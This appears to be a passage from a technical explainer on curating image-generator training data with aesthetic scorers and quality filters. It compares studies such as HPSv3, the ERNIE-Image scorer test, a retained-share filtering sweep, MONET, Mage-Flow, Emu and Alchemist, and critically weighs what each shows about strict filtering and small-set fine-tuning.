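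Some developers rate images with a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Intern Lumina U2* to score each image for aesthetics, technical quality, richness of structure and agreement with the prompt. They then discarded images with missing or illegible text, images that matched their prompts poorly, and finally images outside the top range of aesthetic scores. Unlike LAION's predictor, a vision-language model can detect when an attractive picture has the wrong caption.

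Other scorers learn from comparisons. People see two pictures and choose one, and a program looks for scores that explain their choices. The usual formula is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two pictures. Equal scores give each picture a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point gives the better picture 73%. Elo ratings in chess rest on the same idea: after every game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was a surprise.

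*WeLM-Image* (2026), a report from Tencent's WeChat Vision team, describes an aesthetic scorer of this type. It was trained on comparisons made by people or by other models, so its scores may not reflect human preferences alone. The team used it alongside filters for resolution, blur, duplicates and unsafe content. Together they reduced about 5 billion images to 0.6 billion, but the report doesn't give the share removed by the aesthetic scorer.

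### How HPSv3 learned from agreed judgements

A reward model predicts how much people would like a picture for a given prompt. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a recent example, HPSv3, on pairs of pictures for the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred in each pair. Their dataset contains 1.17 million comparisons among 1.08 million images.

The pictures came from three sources. The team ran newer image generators on prompts from an older preference dataset. It also collected photographs in 12 categories, had a program describe them, and used the descriptions as prompts to make competing pictures. The third source was Midjourney's online community, where users choose a favourite among four versions; the team took 331,955 pictures from it.

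The team kept only the photographs that an older aesthetic predictor, apparently LAION's, scored in the top 10% of their category, which left 57,759. The predictor's scores therefore influenced which photographs people could compare. Selecting within each category did at least keep some product photographs, which tend to score low.

Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs. To qualify, each candidate annotator then had to match the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 of these pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair in the main dataset, considering looks, match with the prompt and overall coherence.

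The team then trained HPSv3 only on pairs where the annotators largely agreed. The paper gives the required agreement as 90% in one place and over 95% in another. If the figure is the share of annotators who chose the same picture, the stricter threshold would require a unanimous vote, since even 18 out of 19 is 94.7%. The Midjourney pairs didn't go through this check, and each relies on one user's choice.

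Keeping only judgements that people agree on makes HPSv3's training data more reliable, but the model then learns little from pairs of images that divide opinion. The training data for LAION's predictor did include divisive pictures, labelled with their average scores.

HPSv3 uses a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It predicts a bell curve for each picture's score and averages the formula above over the two pictures' curves. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the picture that people chose. A wider curve moves this probability towards 50%, which reduces the penalty for a wrong answer. For example, the penalty is 3.0 if the model gives the chosen picture a 5% chance, and 1.2 if it gives it 30%. The model can therefore learn to predict chances closer to 50% for pairs where the recorded choice may be a mistake.

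The bell curves raised accuracy on HPSv3's own test pairs only from 76.3% to 76.9%. The choice of network had a much larger effect, as a version built on CLIP reached only 63.5%.

LAION's older predictor chose the picture that people preferred in 59.9% of the same pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. HPSv3 has an advantage in this comparison because it learned from pairs collected under the same rules and also receives the prompt. The gap was smaller on the older dataset, where LAION's predictor scored 76.8% and HPSv3 scored 85.4%.

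### Four scorers against human ratings

The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), by Baidu's ERNIE team, tested four aesthetic scorers on the same 1,000 images. The team built this test set, called ERIA-1K, to roughly match the mix of image types on the web. About 49% are ordinary photographs, 23% are illustrations or anime, and 11% are posters or other graphic design. The rest are mixed web images, film photographs and a few product images. Older test sets came mainly from photography websites and contained more polished pictures.

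The raters had backgrounds in art, design or photography, and had to pass a test of aesthetic judgement before starting. They saw two pictures at a time and chose the more attractive one. The team rejected ratings from 1 to 10 because a person's idea of a 6 can drift during a session. It also rejected Elo ratings, which needed too many comparisons per picture to become stable.

Raters compared the pictures in Swiss tournaments, in which each round pairs pictures with similar results so far. This concentrates the comparisons on pictures of similar quality, where they are most informative. The tournaments sorted the pictures into ten levels. Each rater ran a separate tournament because results became inconsistent when several people worked on the same one.

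The team then measured how well each program's scores matched these levels. In the table, rank correlation is 1 if the program puts the pictures in the same order as the human ratings, and 0 if its order shows no tendency to match theirs. Linear correlation also accounts for the distances between scores.

| Scorer | Rank correlation | Linear correlation | Scores too highly, according to the ERNIE team |
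|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | 0.29 | 0.31 | AI-generated pictures, anime, casual snapshots |
| ArtiMuse | 0.43 | 0.47 | Black-and-white photographs, amateur pictures of everyday activities |
| UniPercept | 0.45 | 0.47 | Black-and-white photographs, casual snapshots |
| ERNIE-Image-Aes | 0.74 | 0.76 | None reported |

ERNIE-Image-Aes's lead calls for some caution because it is the team's own scorer. The team collected the ratings it was trained on, and the test measures agreement with people who had passed the team's screening. The evidence for the biases in the last column comes partly from a small selection of example pictures.

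The most informative comparison is between ArtiMuse and ERNIE-Image-Aes, a version of ArtiMuse fine-tuned on the team's own human ratings. Fine-tuning raised the rank correlation from 0.43 to 0.74, so new ratings were enough to substantially change how the same underlying network ranked the pictures.

The report attributes the LAION predictor's bias to training data from communities that make AI pictures. This can only be part of the explanation, because about 60% of the predictor's training images were contest photographs. The mismatch at the top of the merged scale may have contributed, but it wouldn't explain the high scores for casual snapshots.

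### What a high score is evidence of

A high score is evidence that a picture resembles those that a particular group of people liked, and the correlations indicate how strong this evidence is. If LAION's predictor scores a picture two standard deviations above average on ERIA-1K, the best straight-line estimate of its human rating is only 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the same score from ERNIE-Image-Aes, the estimate is 1.5 standard deviations above average.

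Errors in the scores become a serious problem at very high thresholds. A threshold of 6.5 on LAION's scale keeps about one image in 3,800. Outstanding pictures are much rarer than good pictures that the predictor scores too high, so many of the images that pass are probably overrated.

Offerman (2023), in *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared the LAION predictor's scores with people's ratings of pictures of buildings. The two agreed only partly, and differed particularly for extreme ratings. Offerman also tested other ways of asking for ratings. Rewording LAION's question or having people choose between two pictures worked no better than the original question, and having them rank pictures worked worse. This casts some doubt on the ERNIE team's preference for comparisons, but the samples were small and included only pictures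 of buildings.

Scores are more trustworthy when averaged over many pictures. LAION's predictor was right on only 59.9% of HPSv3's test pairs, but when Ma and colleagues used its average scores to rank 11 image generators, the rank correlation with human preferences was 0.76. Averaging cancels out random errors but not a shared bias, so a collection can score higher on average just by containing more of the subjects that the predictor favours.

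Taylor and colleagues found that LAION's predictor gives its highest scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits. A very good abstract painting can therefore score below an ordinary view of a harbour, so a low score doesn't show that a picture is a poor example of its kind.

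## What happens when pre-training uses only the highest-scoring images?

In a test by Liang and colleagues, a model pre-trained on only a small, top-scoring part of a collection followed prompts worse than one trained on most of it. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter network six times, once on all 110 million of their images and five times on filtered subsets. The 5% subset gave the worst results and the 65% subset gave the best. Builders of large models still often discard most of the images they collect, but they start with billions, so even a small share is a large set. Some also save their strictest thresholds for the later stages of training.

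### One network, six retained shares

All six models had the same design and were trained for 150,000 steps with 2,048 images per step. The numbers of images and passes in the table follow from this schedule and the share of images kept. GenEval is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Retained share | Distinct images | Passes over the set | GenEval | DPG | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 5% | 5.5 million | 56 | 58.3 | 73.4 | 14.0 |
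| about 30% | 33 million | 9.3 | 62.1 | 73.6 | 13.7 |
| about 50% | 55 million | 5.6 | 64.5 | 74.5 | 13.4 |
| about 65% | 71.5 million | 4.3 | 68.0 | 76.1 | 13.1 |
| about 80% | 88 million | 3.5 | 67.5 | 75.8 | 13.5 |
| 100% | 110 million | 2.8 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 13.5 |

Tightening the filter from 65% to 5% lowered the GenEval score by 9.7 points, while removing it lowered the score by only 1.0. The DPG scores follow the same pattern over a narrower range. FID varied little. The strictest filter had the worst FID, even though the reference pictures come from Midjourney and their polished look might be expected to favor it.

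The strictly filtered model did worse than the 65% model mainly when a prompt combined several elements. It drew a single requested object correctly in 92.2% of pictures, against 97.8% for the 65% model. With two objects, the figures were 55.8% and 72.7%. The gap was similar when the prompt specified a colour for each of two objects (34.8% and 50.0%) or the position of one object relative to another (43.8% and 57.0%). Counting accuracy hardly differed. The gap is probably due to any particular combination being much rarer in the training data than its parts. A set of 5.5 million images may still contain thousands of benches and cows, but only a few pictures that show both.

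### Which differences are larger than chance?

Liang and colleagues report one run for each subset, with no error bars. By a rough calculation, the GenEval test itself, with its usual four pictures per prompt, has a standard error of about 0.9 points for one score and 1.3 points for the difference between two. The loss under strict filtering is more than seven times the standard error of a difference, but the gap between 65% and 100% is smaller than one standard error. Retraining the same network from different random weights would add further variation, which the team did not measure.

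A second network offers a partial check. The team trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on three of the sets, for 100,000 steps:

| Retained share | GenEval | DPG | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 5% | 55.0 | 68.1 | 14.9 |
| about 65% | 62.8 | 70.4 | 13.4 |
| 100% | 60.8 | 69.7 | 15.4 |

The 65% subset beat the full collection on all three measures for both networks, so a light filter probably helps a little. It helped the smaller network more, particularly on FID. For that network, the strictest filter gave a better FID than no filtering but a much worse GenEval score. Strict filtering can therefore bring a model's images closer to a polished reference set while making the model worse at following prompts.

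### Too narrow or too repetitive?

The strict filter changed both the kinds of images and how often they repeated. The sweep did not include a random 5% sample, which would have separated the two effects by repeating images just as often while keeping subjects in roughly their original proportions.

Even so, repetition was probably not the main cause. GenEval rose by 3.8 points between the 5% and 30% subsets, as the number of passes fell from 56 to 9. It rose by another 5.9 points between the 30% and 65% subsets, even though the number of passes fell only from 9 to 4. Nine passes should do almost no harm, since the diffusion models that Zeng and colleagues trained at Princeton tolerated hundreds.

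The Princeton experiment also makes it unlikely that the 30% subset simply had too few images. In that experiment, a random 0.4 million images were nearly enough, whereas the 30% subset had 33 million and still did clearly worse than the 65% subset. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different networks and collections, but it suggests that the stricter filters did harm mostly by removing particular kinds of images needed for training.

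The best share of images to keep probably also depends on how long training lasts, as Goyal and colleagues found for CLIP-type models. The 65% result comes from a run of about 307 million image views, so it may not hold for shorter or longer runs.

### What the strictest filter selected

An image had to pass every threshold to stay in a subset:

| Retained share | Minimum aesthetic score (0–10) | Maximum watermark probability | Minimum sharpness | Minimum entropy (0–8) |
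|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 5% | 5.0 | 0.3 | 800 | 6 |
| about 30% | 4.0 | 0.5 | 600 | 4 |
| about 50% | 3.5 | 0.6 | 500 | 3 |
| about 65% | 3.0 | 0.7 | 400 | 2 |
| about 80% | 3.0 | 0.8 | 200 | 2 |

(The paper labels the watermark limits as minimums, but they make sense only as maximums. All five filters also removed images that were almost entirely dark or almost entirely bright.)

The strictest filter required an aesthetic score of only 5 out of 10, so it did not select the most attractive 5% of the images. It could accept a dull but sharp and detailed photograph that scored 5.1 and reject a beautiful portrait that scored 8 because of its soft background. The sharpness measure depends on abrupt changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and a soft background has few of them.

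The entropy threshold could also remove good pictures. An image that uses 64 levels of grey equally has an entropy of 6, and one that uses four levels equally has an entropy of 2. Pencil drawings, silhouettes and objects on a plain background can easily fall below 6. Some of these show an object more clearly than a busy photograph does, so losing them may have made the model worse at following prompts.

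The sweep can't show how much of the decline came from the aesthetic threshold, because the other thresholds tightened along with it. Between 80% and 65%, the aesthetic threshold did not change. If the slightly better scores at 65% are more than chance, they came from removing blurred and watermarked images, not unattractive ones. A cleaner test of keeping only the most attractive images would raise the aesthetic threshold alone and compare each subset with a random one of the same size.

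### Subjects that went missing

GenEval's prompts name only everyday objects, so a model can score well on it and still be unable to draw many less common things. The 65% model had the best scores of the six, but when Liang and colleagues compared it with the model that received quality scores in training, they found what they call a knowledge gap in the 65% model. Their five examples are a wolf, a camel, the morpho butterfly, the mineral terraces and a pastel portrait of an elderly woman. They think the filter had discarded images of these subjects.

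That explanation is plausible for the butterfly and the terraces but less convincing for wolves and camels, which appear in many photographs. The model that received quality scores also did better in general (70.9 on GenEval, against 68.0), so some of its pictures may be better for reasons unrelated to missing images.

The team also shows pictures from the 5% model as evidence of a pronounced gap. The prompts include a snow leopard's face, a garden at dawn and a rooftop terrace, but none of the five subjects above, so the pictures can't show whether the model draws a morpho butterfly worse as the filter gets stricter.

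### A curated set against a random one

With a large enough collection, a builder can filter strictly and still have many images left. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open dataset of 103.8 million captioned images made from a pool of 2.9 billion. The dataset is 3.6% of the size of the pool, a smaller share than the strictest subset in the sweep, but it contains 19 times as many images as that subset.

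The first step removed the most images. About 2.85 billion of the images came from LAION and COYO, two web collections. The team discarded those smaller than 512 by 512 pixels and those that scored below 5 on LAION's aesthetic predictor, which left 91 million. About a quarter of LAION's English-captioned images score 5 or more, so the size limit probably removed more images than the aesthetic threshold. The team did not apply this step to four smaller collections.

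The team then added pictures made by three AI image generators and removed duplicates, unsafe images and images with watermarks. It also removed all images from a list of stock-photo sites, regardless of their quality. This removed about 270,000 pictures from Unsplash and Pexels, most of them without watermarks.

Aubin and colleagues trained two models with 4 billion parameters, one on the curated set and one on 103.8 million images drawn at random from the pool. The model trained on the curated set scored higher on GenEval, CLIPScore and predicted aesthetic score. The paper plots these gains as curves but doesn't give numbers for them.

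Because both sets had the same number of images, repetition can't explain the result. But the sets differed in much more than their ratings:

- **Captions.** Four vision-language models wrote new captions for the curated images. Most images in the pool came with short, unreliable text from web pages, and the paper doesn't state whether the random images got new captions too. If they did not, captions could account for much of the gain on GenEval, since they made such a large difference in the ImageNet experiment.
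- **AI-generated pictures.** These make up about 13% of the curated set and less than 1% of the pool. In a separate test, the team found that adding moderate amounts of them improved agreement with the prompt.
- **Image size.** Most of the random images were probably smaller than 512 by 512 pixels. Training at that size would have meant enlarging them, which makes them blurry.
- **Duplicates.** The random set still contained them, so it had fewer truly different images than its size suggests.

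The comparison is therefore good evidence for the combination of filtering, new captions and added images, but weak evidence for choosing images by aesthetic score. The output's higher aesthetic score is also unsurprising, since the team selected most of the training images with an aesthetic predictor.

Jasper Research's dataset announcement, *MONET* (2026), presents filtering as a trade-off between losing rare, valuable images and keeping junk that makes the model worse. The 4-billion-parameter model beat some larger ones on GenEval, but those also had different designs and captions, so the result doesn't establish the announcement's conclusion that quality and curation matter more than scale. The smaller model also can't draw text reliably, and Aubin and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of suitable pictures in the dataset.

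### How builders filter billions of images

Production pipelines combine many filters, most of which screen for defects. Liang and colleagues report that Alibaba filters images for its Qwen-Image model in seven stages, with thresholds for faults such as low brightness, blur and watermarks. For HunyuanImage 3.0, Tencent uses three stages and discards over 55% of its images. It applies the same aesthetic thresholds to every type of content, which disadvantages subjects that tend to score low.

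*Mage-Flow* (2026), a report by Microsoft's Mage team, gives more detail. The team started with about 10 billion captioned images and kept about 1.3 billion. It then drew a smaller and cleaner set for each stage of training:

| Stage | Images | Picture size in pixels | Minimum aesthetic score | Maximum watermark probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pre-training stage | 1.2 billion | 256 × 256 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
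| Second pre-training stage | 600 million | about 512 × 512 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Third pre-training stage | 300 million | about 1,024 × 1,024 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 150 million | about 1,024 × 1,024 | 6.5 | 0.05 |

The Mage team appears to have used the same aesthetic scorer as Liang and colleagues. If so, its first threshold, 4.5, was stricter than the cutoff for the 30% subset in the sweep, and its second was stricter than the cutoff for the 5% subset. But Mage's final set of 150 million images is larger than the entire collection Liang and colleagues started with.

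The size of the starting collection matters most for rare subjects. Suppose one image in a million shows a certain fish, and 1% of those images pass the filter. A collection of 10 billion images has 10,000 pictures of the fish, and 100 of them pass. A collection of 110 million has 110, and about one passes. A model can learn something about the fish from 100 pictures, but almost nothing from one.

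Even with a larger collection, the fish becomes rarer relative to subjects that pass the filter more easily, so builders try to restore the balance after filtering. The Mage team samples common subjects less often and adds images of rare ones. At every stage it also rejects pictures in which text covers more than 30% of the area, which would exclude many posters and documents. It then replaces some of the lost text with artificial examples in many fonts, languages and layouts.

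WeChat's *WeLM-Image* kept only 12% of its original images, but most of those had middling aesthetic scores, so the filtered pool was far from a collection of top-rated pictures. It uses the scores both to filter images and to decide how often to sample the ones it keeps.

To protect rare subjects, the WeChat team built a vocabulary of objects, styles, materials, actions and other visual concepts, and gave each concept a quota of images. A program searches the pool for pictures of each concept and checks whether each picture matches. If it finds too few, the team looks for more using alternative names and descriptions. Without this search, the team could fill a quota only by repeating images that had survived the filter. If the surviving fish pictures all came from aquariums, for example, repeating them would teach the model nothing about the fish in the open sea.

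Yu and colleagues look for gaps in their training data by examining the pictures their model generates. The model, Intern Lumina U2, fills in missing pieces of an image instead of removing noise, but its training data can have the same gaps as a diffusion model's. They found it weak at Chinese text, scientific illustrations and designs with a lot of writing. They built a small dataset for each weakness and gave it extra weight in training, because adding more images of every kind would not have targeted the problem.

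### Why the thresholds tighten as training goes on

The Mage team moved from broad to strict filtering so that the model would first learn what as many things as possible look like, and only later concentrate on clean, attractive pictures. This order gives the model a chance to learn from rare subjects before the strict filters remove many of them.

Picture size is another reason for this order. A web photograph of 400 by 400 pixels is large enough for training at 256 by 256 but too small for 1,024 by 1,024. Some defects also matter less in small pictures. A faint watermark, for example, may be barely visible once the picture is shrunk. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains 16 times as many tokens as one of 256 by 256, so training on it takes much more computing power, and it makes sense to use that power on the best images.

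Late stages can also be short enough that repetition doesn't matter. The training schedule Aubin and colleagues give for their main model adds up to about 880 million image views, of which only about 9 million were at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A set of 9 million excellent images would have been enough for that stage without repeats, though over the whole schedule the model would have seen each image almost 100 times.

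What a model learns early can survive later training, as the Boogu model's Western faces did. This is useful if the model has learned to draw a rare butterfly, but a drawback if it has learned to draw watermarks. That is one reason why even the Mage team's first stage excludes the images most likely to have watermarks.

These recipes do not test the effect of the order itself. In *Mage-Flow*, picture size, thresholds and the weighting of subjects all change between stages, so we can't tell from the final model's quality how much the tighter thresholds contributed. The sweep by Liang and colleagues doesn't test it either, because each model used the same subset throughout pre-training. Their 5% subset was too narrow for a whole pre-training run, but it might have worked well in the last stage.

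## Why can a few thousand excellent images improve a model that is already trained?

A few thousand excellent images can improve a model that has finished pre-training, probably because it can already make excellent pictures and only has to learn to make them more often. That is far too few images to teach a model what the world looks like. The idea goes back to Emu, an image generator from Meta. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) pre-trained it on 1.1 billion captioned images and then fine-tuned it on 2,000 that people had picked by hand.

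### How Meta picked 2,000 images

The team started with billions of images. Automatic filters removed those that were offensive, had low aesthetic scores, were covered in text or did not match their captions. That left a few hundred million. A program then sorted the images by subject so the team could balance portraits, food, animals, landscapes, cars and other categories. Further filters, including one based on the number of likes, cut the pool to 200,000.

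General annotators then reduced the 200,000 images to 20,000 by removing mediocre ones that the programs had missed. Specialists who knew the principles of photography chose the best 2,000.

The annotation guidelines called for a well-balanced composition, light that falls from an angle, vibrant colours with strong contrast, and a detailed subject against an uncluttered background. Annotators also had to consider whether a picture was among the best they had ever seen of its subject, so they compared a photograph of a sandwich with other photographs of sandwiches rather than with sunsets. The guidelines still reflect a definite taste. For example, annotators were supposed to avoid images dominated by a single colour, which would rule out most black-and-white photography.

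The team wrote the captions by hand. Fine-tuning ran for at most 15,000 steps of 64 images, so it used each of the 2,000 chosen images up to about 480 times. The team stopped there although the loss was still falling, because longer training on so few images made the model worse at other subjects. The loss could not show this because it measured only how well the network predicted on those 2,000 images.

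### What the fine-tuning changed

Dai and colleagues used two sets of prompts to compare the model before and after fine-tuning: PartiPrompts, a standard set of 1,600, and a set of 2,100 based on real users' requests. Five annotators compared the visual appeal of each pair of images without seeing the prompt. The fine-tuned model won 82.9% of the comparisons on PartiPrompts and 91.2% on the prompts based on users' requests.

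The fine-tuned model also followed prompts somewhat better. On PartiPrompts, annotators found that its picture matched the prompt better in 36.7% of cases and worse in 21.0%, with ties in the rest. The team suspects that the hand-written captions helped, because many pre-training captions were inaccurate.

To see how many images the model needed, the team fine-tuned it on random subsets of the 2,000 and compared the results with SDXL:

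| Images used in fine-tuning | Emu preferred | Tie | SDXL preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 1.4% | 73.9% |
| 100 | 60.3% | 1.5% | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.9% | 35.0% |
| 2,000 | 67.0% | 2.6% | 30.4% |

The first 100 images raised Emu's win rate by 35.5 points, and the other 1,900 added only 6.7.

Some of the first jump may have come from a larger noise offset, a change to the training noise that helps a model produce strong contrast. Dai and colleagues raised the offset from 0.02 to 0.1 during fine-tuning, and they credit this technique with making pictures more attractive. The paper does not report a comparison with a model fine-tuned on 2,000 ordinary photographs with the same offset and equally careful captions, which would have shown how much the choice of images contributed.

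### Selecting from what the model can already do

Dai and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model can already produce highly attractive pictures, but that nothing in pre-training makes it do so every time. One way to write this down is to split the model's pictures for a caption $y$ into two groups:

$$p(x|y) = \alpha\, g(x|y) + (1-\alpha)\, h(x|y)$$

Here $g$ describes excellent pictures, $h$ describes all others, and $\alpha$ is the share that are excellent. Learning $g$ for every subject takes a huge number of images. On this hypothesis, the model has already learned $g$ in pre-training, and fine-tuning mainly raises $\alpha$. Excellent pictures of different subjects share features such as good light and clear composition, so the network can learn these from a few subjects and apply them to the rest.

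This would explain why a set that is far too narrow for pre-training can work well for fine-tuning. A model that never trained on images of a rare fish cannot draw it. But if the fish was in the pre-training data, the model may still be able to draw it after fine-tuning on 2,000 images that include no fish.

The result with 100 images fits the hypothesis well, because so few images could hardly have taught the model much about new subjects. The improvement also extended to sketches and cartoons, although the selection guidelines came from photography. Lee, Millon and colleagues report similar experience in *Krea 2 Technical Report*. The company Krea's image generator goes through an intermediate stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, and they find that this is usually the last stage at which they can give the model abilities such as drawing text or covering a wide range of subjects.

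A more direct test would be to have the untuned model make fifty pictures for each prompt and let people choose the best one. If the untuned model can already make attractive pictures, the chosen ones should be about as attractive as those from the fine-tuned model. Dai and colleagues did not report such a test. They do acknowledge that the fine-tuned model may still struggle with objects it didn't learn properly in pre-training, as their hypothesis implies.

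### Scoring images with a diffusion model's attention maps

Hand-picking images is slow and expensive. In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) tried to automate most of it at the Russian technology company Yandex. They started with about 10 billion web images and removed those that were unsafe, small, damaged, watermarked or nearly identical to others, which left about 300 million.

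To find the best few thousand, they used the attention maps of a diffusion model that had already been trained. An attention map shows how strongly a word in the prompt affects each part of the picture in one layer of the network. The team added a moderate amount of noise to each image ($t = 0.25$) and ran the model on it with a fixed prompt. The prompt was a list of terms such as "complex", "aesthetic", "blurry" and "low quality". For each layer $l$ and word $m$, they calculated the overall strength of the map:

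$$N_{l,m}(x) = \|A_{l,m}(x)\|$$

The next step was to find out which of these strengths were related to quality. The team rated 1,000 images by hand and formed a better group $H$ and a worse group $L$. They then compared every image in $H$ with every image in $L$ and counted how often the better one had the stronger map:

$$s_{l,m} = \sum_{a \in H}\,\sum_{b \in L} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{l,m}(a) > N_{l,m}(b)\big]$$

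The term after the sums is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A combination of layer and word unrelated to quality would give the better image the higher strength about half the time. The team kept the combinations with the highest counts, and an image's final score is the sum of its strengths for those combinations. The team's ratings of the 1,000 images therefore determine which of the diffusion model's measurements are used in the score.

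The Alchemist dataset consists of the 3,350 highest-scoring images, about one in 90,000. A program wrote their captions in the style of moderately detailed user prompts, which had worked better in early tests than exhaustive descriptions.

The team fine-tuned five versions of Stable Diffusion on the dataset, after trying several learning rates and training lengths for each. In the final runs, they trained each model on every image about 120 to 960 times. This took 12 hours of processor time for the oldest model and 576 for the largest, which is very little compared with pre-training.

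### A comparison with LAION's top-rated images

Any 3,350 attractive images might have produced the same improvement. To check this, Startsev and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on 3,350 LAION images that LAION's predictor had scored at 6.5 or more. Three expert annotators then compared the models' pictures for 500 prompts. The table shows how often they preferred the Alchemist version to the untuned model and to the LAION version:

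| Base model | Appeal: against untuned | Appeal: against LAION | Complexity: against untuned | Complexity: against LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 60% | 78% | 73% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 69% | 56% | 81% | 72% |
| SDXL | 61% | 58% | 78% | 78% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 57% | 58% | 67% | 73% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 62% | 57% | 72% | 76% |

With 500 prompts, a figure above about 54% is unlikely to be due to chance, so Alchemist beat the top-rated LAION images on appeal and complexity for all five models. Complexity means richness of detail, which the team deliberately selected for, so the large margins on complexity are less surprising than those on appeal.

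The team reports no human comparison between the LAION versions and the untuned models, but the formula for paired comparisons gives a rough estimate. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the Alchemist version won 57% of comparisons against the untuned model and 58% against the LAION version, so the LAION images seem not to have made the model's output more appealing. The same calculation suggests that the LAION versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and 3.5 Large would beat the untuned models only 53% to 55% of the time, and the LAION version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 would do so 64% of the time. Fine-tuning on a few thousand images with very high aesthetic scores may therefore do little for most models. This fits the earlier point that many images with such high scores are probably overrated.

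Captions were probably not the main reason for the gap, because annotators found that the two versions matched their prompts about equally well. They could still explain part of it if the LAION images kept their original web text. The number of images was not the reason either, because annotators still preferred the Alchemist versions on appeal in 59% to 66% of comparisons when the team used all 31,000 LAION images that were large enough and above the threshold.

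In another experiment, the team replaced the attention-map score with strict thresholds on conventional programs that rate beauty, technical quality and complexity, and built a set as large as Alchemist. Models fine-tuned on this set came closer to the Alchemist versions in appeal. But annotators judged that the Alchemist versions matched the prompt better in 78% to 94% of comparisons and had fewer defects in 62% to 79%. The team thinks the strict thresholds narrowed the range of subjects and favoured overcrowded pictures. The choice of images alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a gap of 94% to 6%. Still, the result suggests that a filter can damage a model in fine-tuning as well as in pre-training.

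### Why extra images helped Emu but not Alchemist

Startsev and colleagues also lowered their threshold to make sets of about 7,000 and 19,000 images. Models fine-tuned on these sets generally did worse than those fine-tuned on the original Alchemist set, whose images annotators preferred on appeal in 60% to 75% of comparisons. The exception was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for which the original set had no clear advantage over the set of 7,000, winning 52% of comparisons on appeal and 47% on complexity. The two oldest models seemed to match prompts slightly better after training on the larger sets.

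Emu, by contrast, kept improving as the number of images rose from 100 to 2,000. The two results are compatible because the two studies added different kinds of images. Dai and colleagues drew their subsets at random from the same 2,000, so the added images were on average as good as the ones already there. Startsev and colleagues added images with lower scores, which made up over 80% of their largest set.

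Dai and colleagues varied only the number of images in their experiment, yet they conclude that builders should always put quality before quantity. The evidence that weaker images do harm comes from Alchemist. Neither team tested whether 20,000 images as good as their best few thousand would have worked even better.

The harm from Alchemist's extra images is surprisingly large. An image ranked 19,000th out of 300 million is still in the top 0.01%, so it should not be much worse than one ranked 3,000th. The team searched for training settings better suited to the larger sets, but found none that closed the gap. Perhaps Alchemist's score can distinguish good images from outstanding ones even at the very top of the ranking, which LAION's predictor does poorly.

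### More defects, and little evidence on variety

Fine-tuning on Alchemist made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large more prone to visible defects. When annotators compared the two versions for defects, they preferred the fine-tuned one only 41% of the time. Startsev and colleagues suggest that the newer models had already gone through some fine-tuning, which the new images may have disrupted. They also point out that a more detailed picture has more places for defects to appear. Neither explanation is complete, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium belongs to the same generation and became more detailed without doing worse on defects.

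The team also measured a Fréchet distance that uses the same formula as FID but a different image-recognition network, again with the Midjourney pictures of MJHQ-30K as the reference set. The distance improved for four of the models, but for SDXL it worsened from 73.4 to 97.4, although annotators liked the fine-tuned pictures better. SDXL's pictures may have become less varied or just less like Midjourney's, and the distance alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

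Both teams say that fine-tuning preserved the model's generality or variety, but they did little to test this. Dai and colleagues rely on pictures still matching their prompts, which shows that the model could still draw what people asked for, but not whether it kept its default variety. Startsev and colleagues rely on example pictures. Neither paper measures how much pictures made for the same prompt differ.

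The selection hypothesis gives a reason to expect less variety in the model's default output. If fine-tuning raises the share of pictures that meet the builder's standard, all other pictures become rarer. Some of those are bad, but others are plain, dim or grainy pictures that a user might want.

### Fine-tuning on six million images

Fine-tuning sets can also be large. Microsoft's Mage team used 150 million images in its last stage of training. Ma, Zhang and colleagues released an open set of over six million with their paper *Fine-T2I* (February 2026). They argue that open models had fallen behind commercial ones partly because companies seldom publish their fine-tuning data.

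All but 168,424 of the images are AI-generated. The team had a language model write 44.8 million prompts with a planned mix of subjects and styles, then removed near-duplicates, unsafe prompts and prompts that did not fit their intended category, which left about 5.2 million. Two recent image generators made pictures from these prompts and from longer versions of them. The team then removed about 70% of the pictures, using an aesthetic score and a vision-language model that checked for defects and mismatches with the prompt. The paper states that its filters removed over 95% of the initial candidates, but most of those were repetitive prompts removed before any pictures were made from them.

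The other images are photographs from Pexels, Pixabay and Unsplash. The team chose these sites because photographers had already judged what was worth uploading. It then kept only photographs that scored at least 6.5 on a newer aesthetic predictor, whose scores are not comparable with those from LAION's predictor.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two models, SDXL and LlamaGen, for about one pass over the data. LlamaGen builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. Annotators preferred the fine-tuned LlamaGen's pictures in 80.7% of comparisons for visual quality and 65.3% for agreement with the prompt. SDXL's GenEval score rose from 0.55 to 0.61, with gains for prompts that named two objects or specified their positions, but almost none for counting.

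After fine-tuning on Alchemist, SDXL's images matched their prompts about as well as before. A much larger set may therefore improve abilities that a few thousand attractive images do not, particularly if its prompts are designed to train those abilities. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different tests and training methods. Ma, Zhang and colleagues also did not fine-tune a model on a few thousand of their own best images, so their results can't show that six million were necessary.

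Fine-tuning on AI-generated pictures also has a drawback, because the model learns the look and the mistakes of the generators that made them. Lee and colleagues exclude such pictures from pre-training because they found that even a small proportion biased the model's output. They think AI-generated pictures are easier to learn than real ones and so limit how good the model can become.

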